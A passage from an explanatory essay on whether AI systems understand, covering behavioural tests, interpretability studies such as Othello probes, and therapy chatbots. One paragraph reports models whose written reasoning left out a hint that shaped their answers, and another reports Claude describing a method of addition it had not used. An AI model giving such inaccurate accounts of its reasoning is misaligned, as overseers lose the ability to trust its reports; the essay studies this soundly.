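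Another criticism of both the original and altered stories is that a reader only has to say what a character thinks, whereas in ordinary life people have to act on their judgements of others. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, therefore had models play games. *Mentalization* means inferring what others believe and intend, and using this to guide one's own choices.

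In the first game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that learned from the player's choices and took into account its own influence on them. In one condition, the researchers asked models to predict the employer's choice before making their own choice. The table gives average payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1.

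| Player | Ordinary instructions | Predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.55 | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.56 | Better than chance |
| DeepSeek | 0.36 | 0.50 | No better than chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.28 | 0.45 | Worse than chance |

Asking for a prediction raised the payoff of all three models that were asked. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer well, so accurate predictions can't explain why the other two improved, and their gains don't show an unused ability to read their opponent. Under ordinary instructions, DeepSeek had shirked in almost 99% of rounds, which made it easy to exploit. It probably did better mainly because it began to vary its choices.

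The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs. The simplest did not reason about the player, the next tried to predict the player's choices, and the most sophisticated also accounted for the player's attempts to predict its own. The researchers replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z so that models couldn't rely on what people usually write about the game.

GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three programs. As the programs became more sophisticated, people did slightly worse and DeepSeek did much worse, but GPT-5 did better. A player with a fixed habit should do worse against an opponent that anticipates habits, so GPT-5's improvement is stronger evidence of mentalization than its high scores.

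The comparison with people was uneven because the models could see the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to remember the rounds and choose within three seconds. These advantages can't explain why GPT-5 did better against harder opponents than easier ones, because it had them against every opponent. But its choices alone can't rule out that it found regularities in the harder programs' moves without representing what those programs predicted.

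### How quickly a test of novelty can age

Researchers can also test AI systems on tasks meant to be unlike anything in their training data. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive environments, similar to simple computer games, without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that when the test appeared in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%.

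In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. ARC Prize verified the result, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The result contradicted any conclusion from the March scores that such models could not cope with unfamiliar problems.

Astra's perfect score came from a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on that same setup, so the ranking of the two models depends on which of Astra's scores we use. The adapted setup may have removed an obstacle that hid Astra's ability, or it may have done part of the task, in which case the 100% measures the model and setup together.

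A test also becomes less novel once developers know its format, because they can train models on similar tasks. A high score then shows that a model can work out unfamiliar rules within a familiar type of game, which is much more than recalling stored answers but less than being able to deal with any new situation. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025), which charts the progress of successive Claude, Gemini and GPT models on reasoning tests, describes the present as an era of "saturation". A test is saturated when scores are too high to distinguish good systems from better ones.

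### Potemkin understanding

A few good questions are usually enough to test whether a student understands a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works for people and may not work for AI. People misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways, so a short test can rule out all of them.

A haiku in English usually has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Suppose, for simplicity, that people misunderstand what a haiku is only in the three ways shown below. A student reads two poems about traffic and says whether each is a haiku.

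| What the student thinks a haiku is | Poem with 5, 7 and 5 syllables | Poem with 5, 8 and 5 syllables |
|---|---|---|
| Three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (correct) | Yes | No |
| Three lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | No | Yes |
| Any three-line poem about nature | No | No |
| Any three-line poem | Yes | Yes |

Only a student with the correct idea answers "yes" and then "no", so the two questions together are enough. Mancoridis and colleagues state the argument generally:

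1. An *interpretation* of a concept is a function f that assigns 1 to every case it counts as valid and 0 to every other case. The correct interpretation is f*.
2. F_h is the set of all interpretations that people actually have, including the mistaken ones.
3. A *keystone* S is a smallest set of questions that only the correct member of F_h gets entirely right. If f belongs to F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.
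4. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers every question in the keystone correctly but its interpretation is not f*.

The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were supposedly façades with no real houses behind them. A model could interpret the concept of a haiku in a way no person does, such as by applying the right rule to poems about traffic but not to poems about love. Such a model would pass the two-question test, and we would wrongly conclude that it understood haikus.

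Mancoridis and colleagues tested how often seven models could define a concept but not use it. The 32 concepts came from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The researchers first asked for definitions, assuming that a person who can define a concept clearly can also use it. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked the models to say whether an example fitted the concept, produce an example under certain constraints, or edit an example so that it did or did not fit.

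The *potemkin rate* is the share of these tasks that a model gets wrong when it has defined the concept correctly. In the classification task, a model that guesses between "yes" and "no" is wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make a rate of 1 equivalent to guessing. The overall classification rate was 0.55, which means that the models misclassified about 27.5% of examples. The table gives the error rates before doubling.

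| Model | Misclassified an example | Failed to produce an example | Failed to edit an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All models | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to write in that scheme, it used words that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. A person who misunderstood the scheme would probably have defended the poem, and one who understood it would have chosen words that did rhyme.

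A second procedure has a model test itself. The model answers a question correctly, writes five related questions, answers them, and then grades answers to them in separate conversations. In one case, a model correctly identified people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents as second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins. When grading, it rejected that answer. Across nine models, the grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a minimum because the count misses mistakes that a model makes and then approves.

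A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, correctly defining a concept doesn't show that a person understands it either. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not give the whole test to people. The reply also questions the material on psychological biases, 40 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Even experts may disagree about whether such a post shows a particular bias.

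These objections weaken the claim that the models' mistakes are unlike any human's, but they don't affect the more practical finding that a correct definition was poor evidence that a model could use the concept. Definitions are among the easiest things to learn from text, because textbooks and dictionaries repeat them often.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition. This made only a modest difference to how often models then answered all ten further questions correctly. But that standard is demanding, since a system with a 90% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, would meet it only 35% of the time.

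All of these models are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems. The gap between knowing a concept and using it can also vary within a single model. The model that solved the Unique Games Conjecture had to use the relevant concepts in a new construction, which took more than knowing their definitions. That is strong evidence that it can use those concepts, but not that it grasps rhyme or game theory.

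### When a failure counts

A system may fail a test even though it has the competence the test is meant to measure. According to van Duijn and colleagues, Firestone (2020) argues that comparisons between people and machines should account for this. People often receive instructions, practice rounds and reminders to pay attention, while a model gets the question without preparation. A fair comparison would give both the same help or put both under the same limits. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that they could have strengthened their study by letting people see the past rounds or by restricting the models.

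Millière and Rathkopf (2026) warn against *anthropocentric bias*. One form is dismissing an ability because a system doesn't achieve it in a recognisably human way. Another is holding models to standards that people would not meet. A critic would risk the second form by calling a model's poor rhymes proof that it doesn't understand, without checking how often people make similar mistakes.

The opposite mistake is to excuse every failure. If a defender can always blame an awkward format or unclear instructions, no result could count against the system. Anyone who offers such an excuse should therefore predict that the system will succeed once researchers remove the obstacle.

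Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested whether three small models could tell what people know and predict what they will do. For example, a model might be asked whether a shopper who picks up a sealed carton of sour milk knows the milk is sour, or whether the shopper will buy it. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, correctly answered 99.4% of questions about what people knew but only 28.9% of those about what they would do. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%, so the model was making a systematic error, perhaps treating the characters as if they knew what the reader knew.

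When the researchers added a reminder about the character's state of mind, the model's accuracy about behaviour rose to 63.2%. The model could already state most of the information in the reminder, so much of its original failure was a failure to use that information. Answered examples from related scenarios raised accuracy to 66.0%. But they lowered accuracy on a third kind of question, whether the character's behaviour was reasonable, from 26.2% to 14.0%. A better grasp of what people know should have helped with both kinds of question, so the examples may instead have taught the model a pattern that helped with one and hurt its performance on the other.

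Help can also give away the answer, as von Osten's head movements did. Saxena and colleagues caution that improvement after such help does not show that the model had all the necessary knowledge from the start. Continued failure does not prove that the model lacks the ability either, since different help might have worked.

A dispute in 2025 showed how much the format of a task can matter. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well with a few disks but failed completely beyond a certain number. The researchers saw this as a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

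The models had to write out every move, and a puzzle with n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A system that knew the method perfectly but had a 0.1% chance of error on each move would finish a 10-disk puzzle, which needs 1,023 moves, without a mistake only 36% of the time. It would almost never finish a 15-disk puzzle, which needs 32,767. Failure on the larger puzzles is therefore weak evidence that a system doesn't understand the method.

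Alex Lawsen made a related objection in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that he later described as a joke and that contained some errors. He argued that the models were running out of room for their answers, and reported that they could write a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks. Writing a program avoids the space limit, but the models could have memorised it, because it is a standard textbook exercise. Lawsen also pointed out that some versions of another puzzle, about ferrying people across a river, had no solution, so the models' failure on those versions is not evidence about their abilities.

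Length doesn't explain all the failures, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but not a version of the river puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had seen few examples of the river puzzle. As evidence that the model depended on familiar problems, this comparison is better than the collapse on long puzzles, which attracted most of the attention.

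### Which patterns are evidence of understanding

We learn most from an altered question when we compare the result with that on the original. Suppose a system that understands passes each question with probability 0.9, while a system that relies on a shortcut passes the original with probability 0.9 and the altered one with probability 0.1. Now suppose the alteration also introduces an unrelated obstacle, such as an awkward answer format, which lowers the probability that a system with understanding passes the altered question to 0.4. The table assumes that the prior probability that the system understands is 0.20 and that the results on the two questions are otherwise independent.

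| Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Passes both, no obstacle | 9 | 0.69 |
| Passes only the original, no obstacle | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Passes both despite the obstacle | 4 | 0.50 |
| Passes only the original, with the obstacle | 0.67 | 0.14 |

When a test includes an obstacle unrelated to understanding, a failure is almost no evidence that the system doesn't understand, but a success is still fairly good evidence that it does. Researchers should remove the obstacle and test again before concluding that the system lacks understanding. The new test shouldn't include hints that would also help a system with no understanding.

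A wrong answer can also suggest how the model reached it. In the question about what the person with the transparent bag expects, a shortcut based on the usual plot would explain the answer "chocolate" but not "pencils." Likewise, a model that answers 89 to the sum in base 9 has probably added in base 10, while an answer of 99 looks more like a slip in carrying.

A system that understands should change its answer when a relevant detail changes and keep it when an irrelevant one does. Researchers need to check both, because models can learn the altered tests too. Ullman's transparent bag test was published in 2023, so a model may have learned that transparent bags reveal their contents. We could wrap the popcorn in foil inside the transparent bag, so the person again has only the label to go on and should expect chocolate. If the person packed the bag, they should expect popcorn whatever the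 label says. If we change only the bag's colour, the answer should stay the same.

Turing's examiner questioned the writer of the sonnet in much the same way. A system that correctly answers a long and unpredictable series of such questions is unlikely to be using a simple shortcut. It could still be using one that nobody has thought to test for, so researchers also look for the internal processes that produce the answers.

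## Looking inside the system

Researchers can record and change the activity inside an AI system while it works, which they cannot do with a person. Some philosophers think only this kind of internal evidence can settle whether a system understands.

Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, argues that correct answers can't show how a system reached them. A system could get an arithmetic problem right by applying the rules of arithmetic, recalling a nearly identical problem or exploiting a quirk in the question's wording. Konigsberg concludes that better benchmarks won't help, because every evaluation that observes only inputs and outputs has the same limitation.

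His own favourite example suggests that this is too strong. In 1971, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object turned to different angles. Each 60 degrees of rotation added about a second to the response time. Comparing lists of features should not take longer for larger angles, so the participants were probably rotating a mental image. Shepard and Metzler inferred this from behaviour, by measuring response times as well as whether the answers were right.

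Konigsberg accepts that altered questions also give indirect evidence about process. A system that produces o₁ and then o₂ must use a mechanism that belongs to both M(o₁) and M(o₂), so each well-chosen question can narrow the set of possible mechanisms. Behaviour alone never narrows it to one, because Block's lookup table can produce any outputs. However, Shieber's arithmetic rules out such a table for real machines. Konigsberg's argument still supports a narrower claim, that a high score alone is weak evidence about process.

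Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, argues that we trust psychological tests of children and animals partly because of what we already know about them. When a crow bends a piece of straw to fetch food, we also know from evolutionary biology and brain studies that its inner workings resemble ours in important ways, so a mindless routine is a less likely explanation. We have no such background knowledge about a language model, so Grzankowski thinks researchers need to examine its internal processes.

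The usual reply is that we credit other people with understanding without inspecting their brains. But other explanations of success are more plausible for a language model than for a person, as Maudlin's objection to the *Nature* article implies. Good behavioural tests can rule out some of these explanations, and internal evidence may rule out others.

Grzankowski's example is GPT-2 Small, an early language model that can finish a sentence such as "John and Mary went shopping, and John handed some milk to" by adding "Mary". Researchers traced this to a part of the network that finds the names in the sentence, discards any that occur twice and outputs the one that remains. Grzankowski considers this mechanical pattern matching, because it doesn't depend on what giving is or who is giving.

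A behavioural test could expose the same rule, but looking inside the system shows researchers which sentence to try. In "John and Mary went shopping, Mary was thirsty, and John handed some milk to", both names occur twice, so a system that relied only on the rule would have no name left to choose.

### What an Othello network knows about the board

Grzankowski thinks a system with cognition must use its internal states because of what they represent. He borrows an account of this from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Suppose a brain state reliably occurs when ripe fruit hangs over an animal, and the animal learns to reach up whenever the state occurs because reaching then brings food. The state now represents fruit, and the animal reaches because of what it represents. Researchers who look for such a state in a network therefore have to show that it carries the information, for which they use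 probes, and that it affects what the network does, for which they use interventions.

The standard example of both is a network trained on Othello, a board game played on 64 squares. Each new disc must trap some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of past moves doesn't directly show the current state of the board.

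In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million computer-generated games of Othello. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3 or C5, and the model received no rules or picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Another version, trained without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so it couldn't have been reciting whole games from memory.

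To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes on its internal activity. At each layer, this activity is a list of 512 numbers, x. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · x + b

The researchers choose the weights w and the constant b using positions where they know the answer. For each square, the probe calculates one score for "black", one for "white" and one for "empty", and picks the highest. If the probe then does well on new positions, the activity must contain information about the board.

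These linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of the squares. A more complex probe, itself a small neural network, was wrong about only 1.7%. Such a powerful probe might compute the board from traces of the moves, so Li and colleagues tried the same kind of probe on an untrained network, where it was wrong about 26.2% of the squares. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something the Othello network had learned.

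Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the first linear probes had been trained to predict the wrong labels. When they replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, a linear probe identified up to 99.6% of the squares correctly. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, and a linear probe can't convert between the two descriptions because it only computes weighted sums. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the information.

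A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information either. For example, a probe could identify nearly three quarters of the squares from the untrained network's activity, although the network's predictions were almost all illegal.

Nanda and colleagues therefore edited the network's internal board. For a given square, they took the direction v that the probe associated with "mine", "yours" or "empty" and added it to the activity:

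x′ = x + αv

Here α sets the strength of the edit. If the network relies on its internal board, its predictions should now be legal on the edited board, even though the list of moves it received hasn't changed. The researchers tested this on 1,000 positions. When the edited board had N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

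| Change to the internal board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The edits changed the predictions almost exactly as expected. Li and colleagues had obtained similar results with a more complicated method, including on boards that no legal series of moves could produce. The network can't have learned the right moves for those boards by seeing the boards in training.

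*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) repeats an analogy by Kenneth Li. A crow that has only heard people call out their Othello moves starts to call out legal moves too. Someone finds seeds by its perch, arranged like the board, and rearranges them. If the crow then calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, it must be using the seeds.

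The network doesn't always seem to need its full representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes identified the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where a probe could recover every square. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler cues may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board representation late in the game still changed the predictions, with only 0.11 errors on average, so the network probably uses both the representation and simpler cues.

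There is a strong case that this network understands which moves are legal, because it represents the current board and uses that representation to work them out. Li and colleagues trained it on random legal moves, so nothing in its training rewarded learning which moves are good. Larger models can learn the board too. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) studied several newer models, and Beckmann and Queloz report that these developed strikingly similar internal boards.

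### Good predictions from a wrong model

A network can also predict well without an accurate model of its subject. Chen and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues in which a network trained on taxi routes predicted routes well. But the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible arrangements of streets.

A network's predictions can imply a map. If it predicts a right turn at a junction, the implied map must have a street leading off to the right there. The same streets must be open to every taxi at that junction, whichever way it came. A network that has only learned which turns usually follow which others can get common routes right and still make contradictory predictions about rare ones. This problem would not show up in its score on ordinary journeys, but a driver who had to make an unusual detour might discover it.

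Vafa and colleagues' orbit network predicted positions almost perfectly, but when it was given the new task of predicting forces, its predictions didn't follow Newton's law. A network that had used this law to predict the positions should have needed little further training to predict the forces. The comparison model, which was given the planets' true masses, did follow the law, so the new task and the search for a formula were both possible.

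The comparison was not quite even, though, because the network received only the planets' positions. These gave it little information about the planets' masses, on which the forces depend. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path, because gravity pulls harder on a heavier planet but the planet is also harder to move. The missing information may explain part of the network's failure, but probably not all of it. A network that had the rest of the law right would still predict that the force falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. But the formula that best described this network's predictions changed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

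The different training tasks may explain why the Othello network learned its board and the orbit network didn't learn Newton's law. Nobody can reliably pick out legal Othello moves without knowing the current position, but someone who knows the shape of a planet's orbit can predict its next position without thinking about forces. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a model learns a distinction only if it improves the model's predictions. *From Kepler to Newton* found that networks given only two positions learned a Newtonian model, which fits this explanation because two points aren't enough to fix the shape of an ellipse. When we infer understanding from success at a task, we should therefore ask whether the task could be done as well without understanding.

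Vafa and colleagues relied mainly on these networks' outputs to infer what the networks had learned. This is further evidence that we can learn from some behavioural tests how a system produces its answers. The tests worked because they checked whether many answers could all be true of one world, or whether the network could use its knowledge for something new.

### Asking the system how it did it

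A system's explanation of how it reached an answer may not match its internal activity, though asking for an explanation is much easier than looking inside. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared the two in one model. According to Beckmann and Queloz, Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59 by several routes at once. One gave a rough sum of 92, another gave the last digit as 5, and a third gave the last two digits as 95. Together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

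Claude's explanation described a correct way to add, but not the one it had used. The schoolbook method is common in the text that models learn from, so Claude would probably have described it whatever its internal process had been. The explanation therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence about that process, though it is much better evidence that Claude knows the schoolbook method.

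Claude's unusual methods don't show that it fails to understand addition. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers added. A person might also reason that 36 and 59 come to a bit over 90 and that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Whether these methods amount to understanding depends partly on whether they still work for unfamiliar numbers.

The reasoning that models write before they answer can also mislead. Konigsberg cites experiments in which a question included a hint, such as a professor's suggestion that a particular answer was right. The hint influenced the models' answers, but their written reasoning didn't mention it. In other experiments, researchers cut the written reasoning short or put errors into it, and the final answer often stayed the same, so the models evidently hadn't depended on those steps.

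Altering the written steps in this way is a kind of intervention that can also support an explanation. If changing a step changes the answer as it should, the step probably matters, and the explanation deserves more weight.

A model can show that it understands a proof by answering questions about the proof, even if its account of how it found the proof is wrong.

### Concepts, facts and principles

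Beckmann and Queloz argue that findings from inside neural networks support describing them as understanding at three levels. One level, *conceptual understanding*, means connecting different appearances of the same thing. In 2024, researchers found a pattern of activity, called a *feature*, in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. Its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its physical form by claiming to be the bridge.

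This experiment shows that the feature can affect what Claude writes. It is weaker evidence about how Claude normally uses the feature, because the researchers pushed it far beyond its usual range. The Othello edits were more informative about normal use, because each one should have changed the legal moves in a specific way.

The next level, *state-of-the-world understanding*, means connecting concepts in ways that match the facts, such as Michael Jordan with basketball. Some of these connections stay fixed after training, but the Othello network updates its internal representation of the board after every move.

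A model has *principled understanding*, the highest level, when it uses one rule to generate many facts. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a small network that learned to add on a circle of 113 numbers, much as we add hours on a 12-hour clock. On this circle, 55 + 71 is 13, because the ordinary sum is 126 and counting returns to 0 after 112. At first the network memorised its training examples and did poorly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it started to get nearly all the others right.

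Researchers then worked out the method it had learned. It treats each number as an angle, so adding two numbers means turning by one angle and then the other. It scores each possible answer c to the sum a + b with the formula

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

which has its maximum value of 1 when c is correct. The whole number k determines how quickly the angles go around the circle. With k = 1, the wrong answer 12 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, 13. With k = 20, it scores only 0.44, but some other wrong answers come close to 1. The network combines the scores for five values of k, and only the right answer does well on all of them.

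The change happened because the researchers penalised large weights in the network, which favoured one compact method over many stored answers. In effect, a program like LOOK-UP became more like EQUATION. This is probably the clearest known case of a network replacing memorised cases with a rule, although adding on a circle is a very simple task.

### A mixture of good and bad methods

Beckmann and Queloz describe large models as a "motley mix" in which general rules, stored answers and crude shortcuts all contribute to the same output. When researchers in one study removed the parts of a model that mattered for only a few inputs, the model became worse at reciting text and recalling facts but kept most of its ability to reason logically.

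A faulty mechanism in a model may override a sound one. Researchers found a part of one model that correctly processed the logical form of an argument, but other parts responded to whether its content was plausible. The model was therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" than one about apples being fruit. Under the distinction between competence and performance that is used for people, finding the logical mechanism is evidence of the model's competence but doesn't guarantee its performance on the next argument.

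Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a model with some understanding may not deserve the trust we would give a person with the same understanding. They accept that people use shortcuts too, but argue that people can override them and look for a few principles that explain many facts. But people are also more likely to reject valid arguments when the conclusions are hard to believe, so the contrast is less sharp than they suggest. Even without a sharp contrast, a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling patient needs to know which of its mechanisms will produce the answer.

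One of Beckmann and Queloz's doubts now looks out of date. They thought that models found it much harder to discover a new principle while solving a problem than to use one learned in training, and cited an earlier test in the ARC-AGI series. The high scores on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026 show that the leading models can now work out unfamiliar rules as they go, but not which mechanisms the models use to do it.

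### Disagreements about what would count

Philosophers who accept the same findings draw different conclusions from them. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a fairly undemanding standard, under which a system understands a property of its subject if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, is reliably connected to the subject and supports reliable predictions. Freeborn counts a regularity as real if a description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts much better than chance.

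Freeborn thinks neural networks often meet this standard, but their understanding is usually "fractured". Their internal variables tend not to match the natural ones, and their ability is spread over many methods that each work in a limited area. This resembles Beckmann and Queloz's mixture of mechanisms, but Freeborn stresses that networks generally fall short of scientific understanding. By his standard, the orbit network might partly understand where planets will be, but it would hardly understand the forces on them.

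In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have set for representing the world. These include carrying information, affecting behaviour, having a structure that mirrors what is represented, and having arisen through a process of selection, such as training. They are much less sure that models have beliefs and desires, because it's unclear whether models are disposed to act in stable enough ways. So a model could represent falling objects without having a whole mind, and it may not need one to understand them.

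Sceptics can question whether a pattern that researchers find is a representation. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a comparison with climate models, which may have no variable for jet streams even though someone who knew what to look for could detect them in the calculations. We wouldn't say that such a model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the pattern for the Othello board has a simple linear form, that its layout resembles the real grid, and that editing it changes the predicted moves. The last reply is the strongest, because the method used to find the pattern may have produced part of the resemblance. Li and colleagues found traces of a grid even when they applied their method to random transformations of the moves.

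The tools have similar problems in larger models, where one neuron usually contributes to many features. Researchers often separate the features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to represent the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Critics have found that some of these features don't carry over to new data and that others are statistical artefacts.

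These explanations are also very incomplete. GPT-2 Small has about 117 million parameters, while outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 1.7 trillion, or roughly 14,500 times as many. Anthropic's researchers have traced mechanisms in much larger models than GPT-2 Small, but typically for particular prompts, and a mechanism that explains how a model handles one sum or sentence may play no part in how it handles another.

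Even a complete description of a network wouldn't by itself settle whether it understands. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody has established which internal properties constitute understanding. It's unclear, for example, how accurate or abstract a model of the world must be, or whether it must connect with the system's other knowledge. Grzankowski acknowledges that he can't give a full list of conditions for intelligence. Without such a list, a defender and a critic can examine almost any useful mechanism and disagree about whether it's understanding or a trick.

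Researchers can reduce this freedom by saying in advance what a mechanism would have to do. Someone who thinks a model understands giving could predict that the part of the network that chooses "Mary" distinguishes the giver from the receiver, and that swapping the two inside the network will change the answer to "John". The name-counting rule in GPT-2 Small would fail this test because it doesn't distinguish the giver from the receiver.

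## A worked case: does a therapy chatbot understand its patients?

People tell chatbots about their panic attacks, their marriages and their grief, and some of these chatbots have helped patients in clinical trials. Whether a chatbot also understands its patients depends partly on choices about which philosophers disagree. Chen and colleagues, who devised the example of the two falling-object programs, recommend making these choices explicit in five steps:

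1. Specify the system, S.
2. Specify the target, T, which is whatever S is supposed to understand.
3. Choose a notion of understanding. It may concern abilities, internal models or both, and it may add a requirement about causal history or conscious experience.
4. Check whether the evidence suits that notion and supports a claim as broad as the one in dispute. If it doesn't, narrow S or T.
5. State whether S understands T.

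People who don't specify what they mean by "understanding" tend to talk past one another. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists arguing about whether a system understands anxiety. One points to its internal representations, another to its test scores, another to its history, and the last to whether it ever feels anxious. Even if they agreed on all the facts, they could still reach different conclusions about whether the system understands anxiety.

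### The system, the target and the notion

"Therapy chatbot" can mean ChatGPT without special instructions, the same model with instructions to be supportive, or a program built for therapy. The system being tested can also include people. In the best-known trial, of a chatbot called Therabot, researchers checked the conversations and stood ready to step in if a patient was in danger, so the results strictly apply to Therabot with this supervision.

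The target needs even more care. Imagine a patient, Maya, who has been depressed since her divorce and has stopped going to her choir. A therapist could understand three different things:

- **Therapy techniques.** One technique is to plan enjoyable activities, because doing them can improve a person's mood. A therapist who understands it knows when it is suitable and how to adjust it if it fails.
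- **Depression.** People who are depressed often withdraw from others, which leaves them with fewer enjoyable experiences and can make the depression worse.
- **Maya.** She may have left the choir because singing no longer gives her pleasure, or because her former husband sings there too. Going back might help in the first case and hurt in the second.

A newly qualified therapist may understand the techniques and depression very well but not yet understand Maya. The same could be true of a system, so evidence that it understands one of these may be only weak evidence that it understands another.

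Nearly all the evidence about therapy chatbots concerns what they do, so it makes sense to begin with an ability-based notion of understanding.

### Ratings of replies and sessions

*When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch et al., 2025) compared ChatGPT with human therapists. The Decoder's *ChatGPT passes Turing test for psychotherapy, study says* reports that 13 experienced therapists and ChatGPT replied to 18 short written scenes about couples in therapy. The 830 participants correctly identified the therapists' replies 56.1% of the time and ChatGPT's 51.2% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

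Participants also rated the replies and in most cases preferred ChatGPT's. According to Fortune's *In a showdown of psychotherapists vs. ChatGPT, the latter wins* (2025), they judged whether each reply showed empathy and an understanding of the speaker, suited a therapy setting, was relevant to different cultural backgrounds and was something a good therapist would say. They rated ChatGPT's replies particularly highly for understanding the speaker.

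The study had no patients, so that rating is not direct evidence that ChatGPT understands them. The speakers were characters in vignettes, so they could not say whether the writer of a reply had understood them, and neither ChatGPT nor the therapists could ask them anything. Hatch and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a therapeutic context as a limitation. At most, the ratings are evidence that ChatGPT can write a reply that sounds understanding to an onlooker.

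Several other things could have produced the preference:

- **Style.** The magazine Relevant points out that ChatGPT's replies were longer and more detailed. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same word limit and having an editor match the tone.
- **Belief about the author.** Participants gave higher ratings to replies they thought a human had written. But they credited 56.1% of the therapists' replies to a human and only about 49% of ChatGPT's, so this effect should have favoured the therapists.
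- **Agreement.** A reply may seem understanding because it takes the speaker's side. Couples offer a neat way to test this, because the other partner could tell the same story. A system that supported whoever was speaking would contradict itself.

Attention can't explain the result, because nobody received any therapy.

Whole therapy sessions provide better evidence. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Arthur Bran Herbener and colleagues in which 65 students with mild to moderate distress each had a 30-minute session with a chatbot. The chatbot offered cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people identify and change unhelpful thoughts and behaviour. Trained graduate students then rated the transcripts on a standard scale of therapists' skill, on which 40 out of 66 counts as competent.

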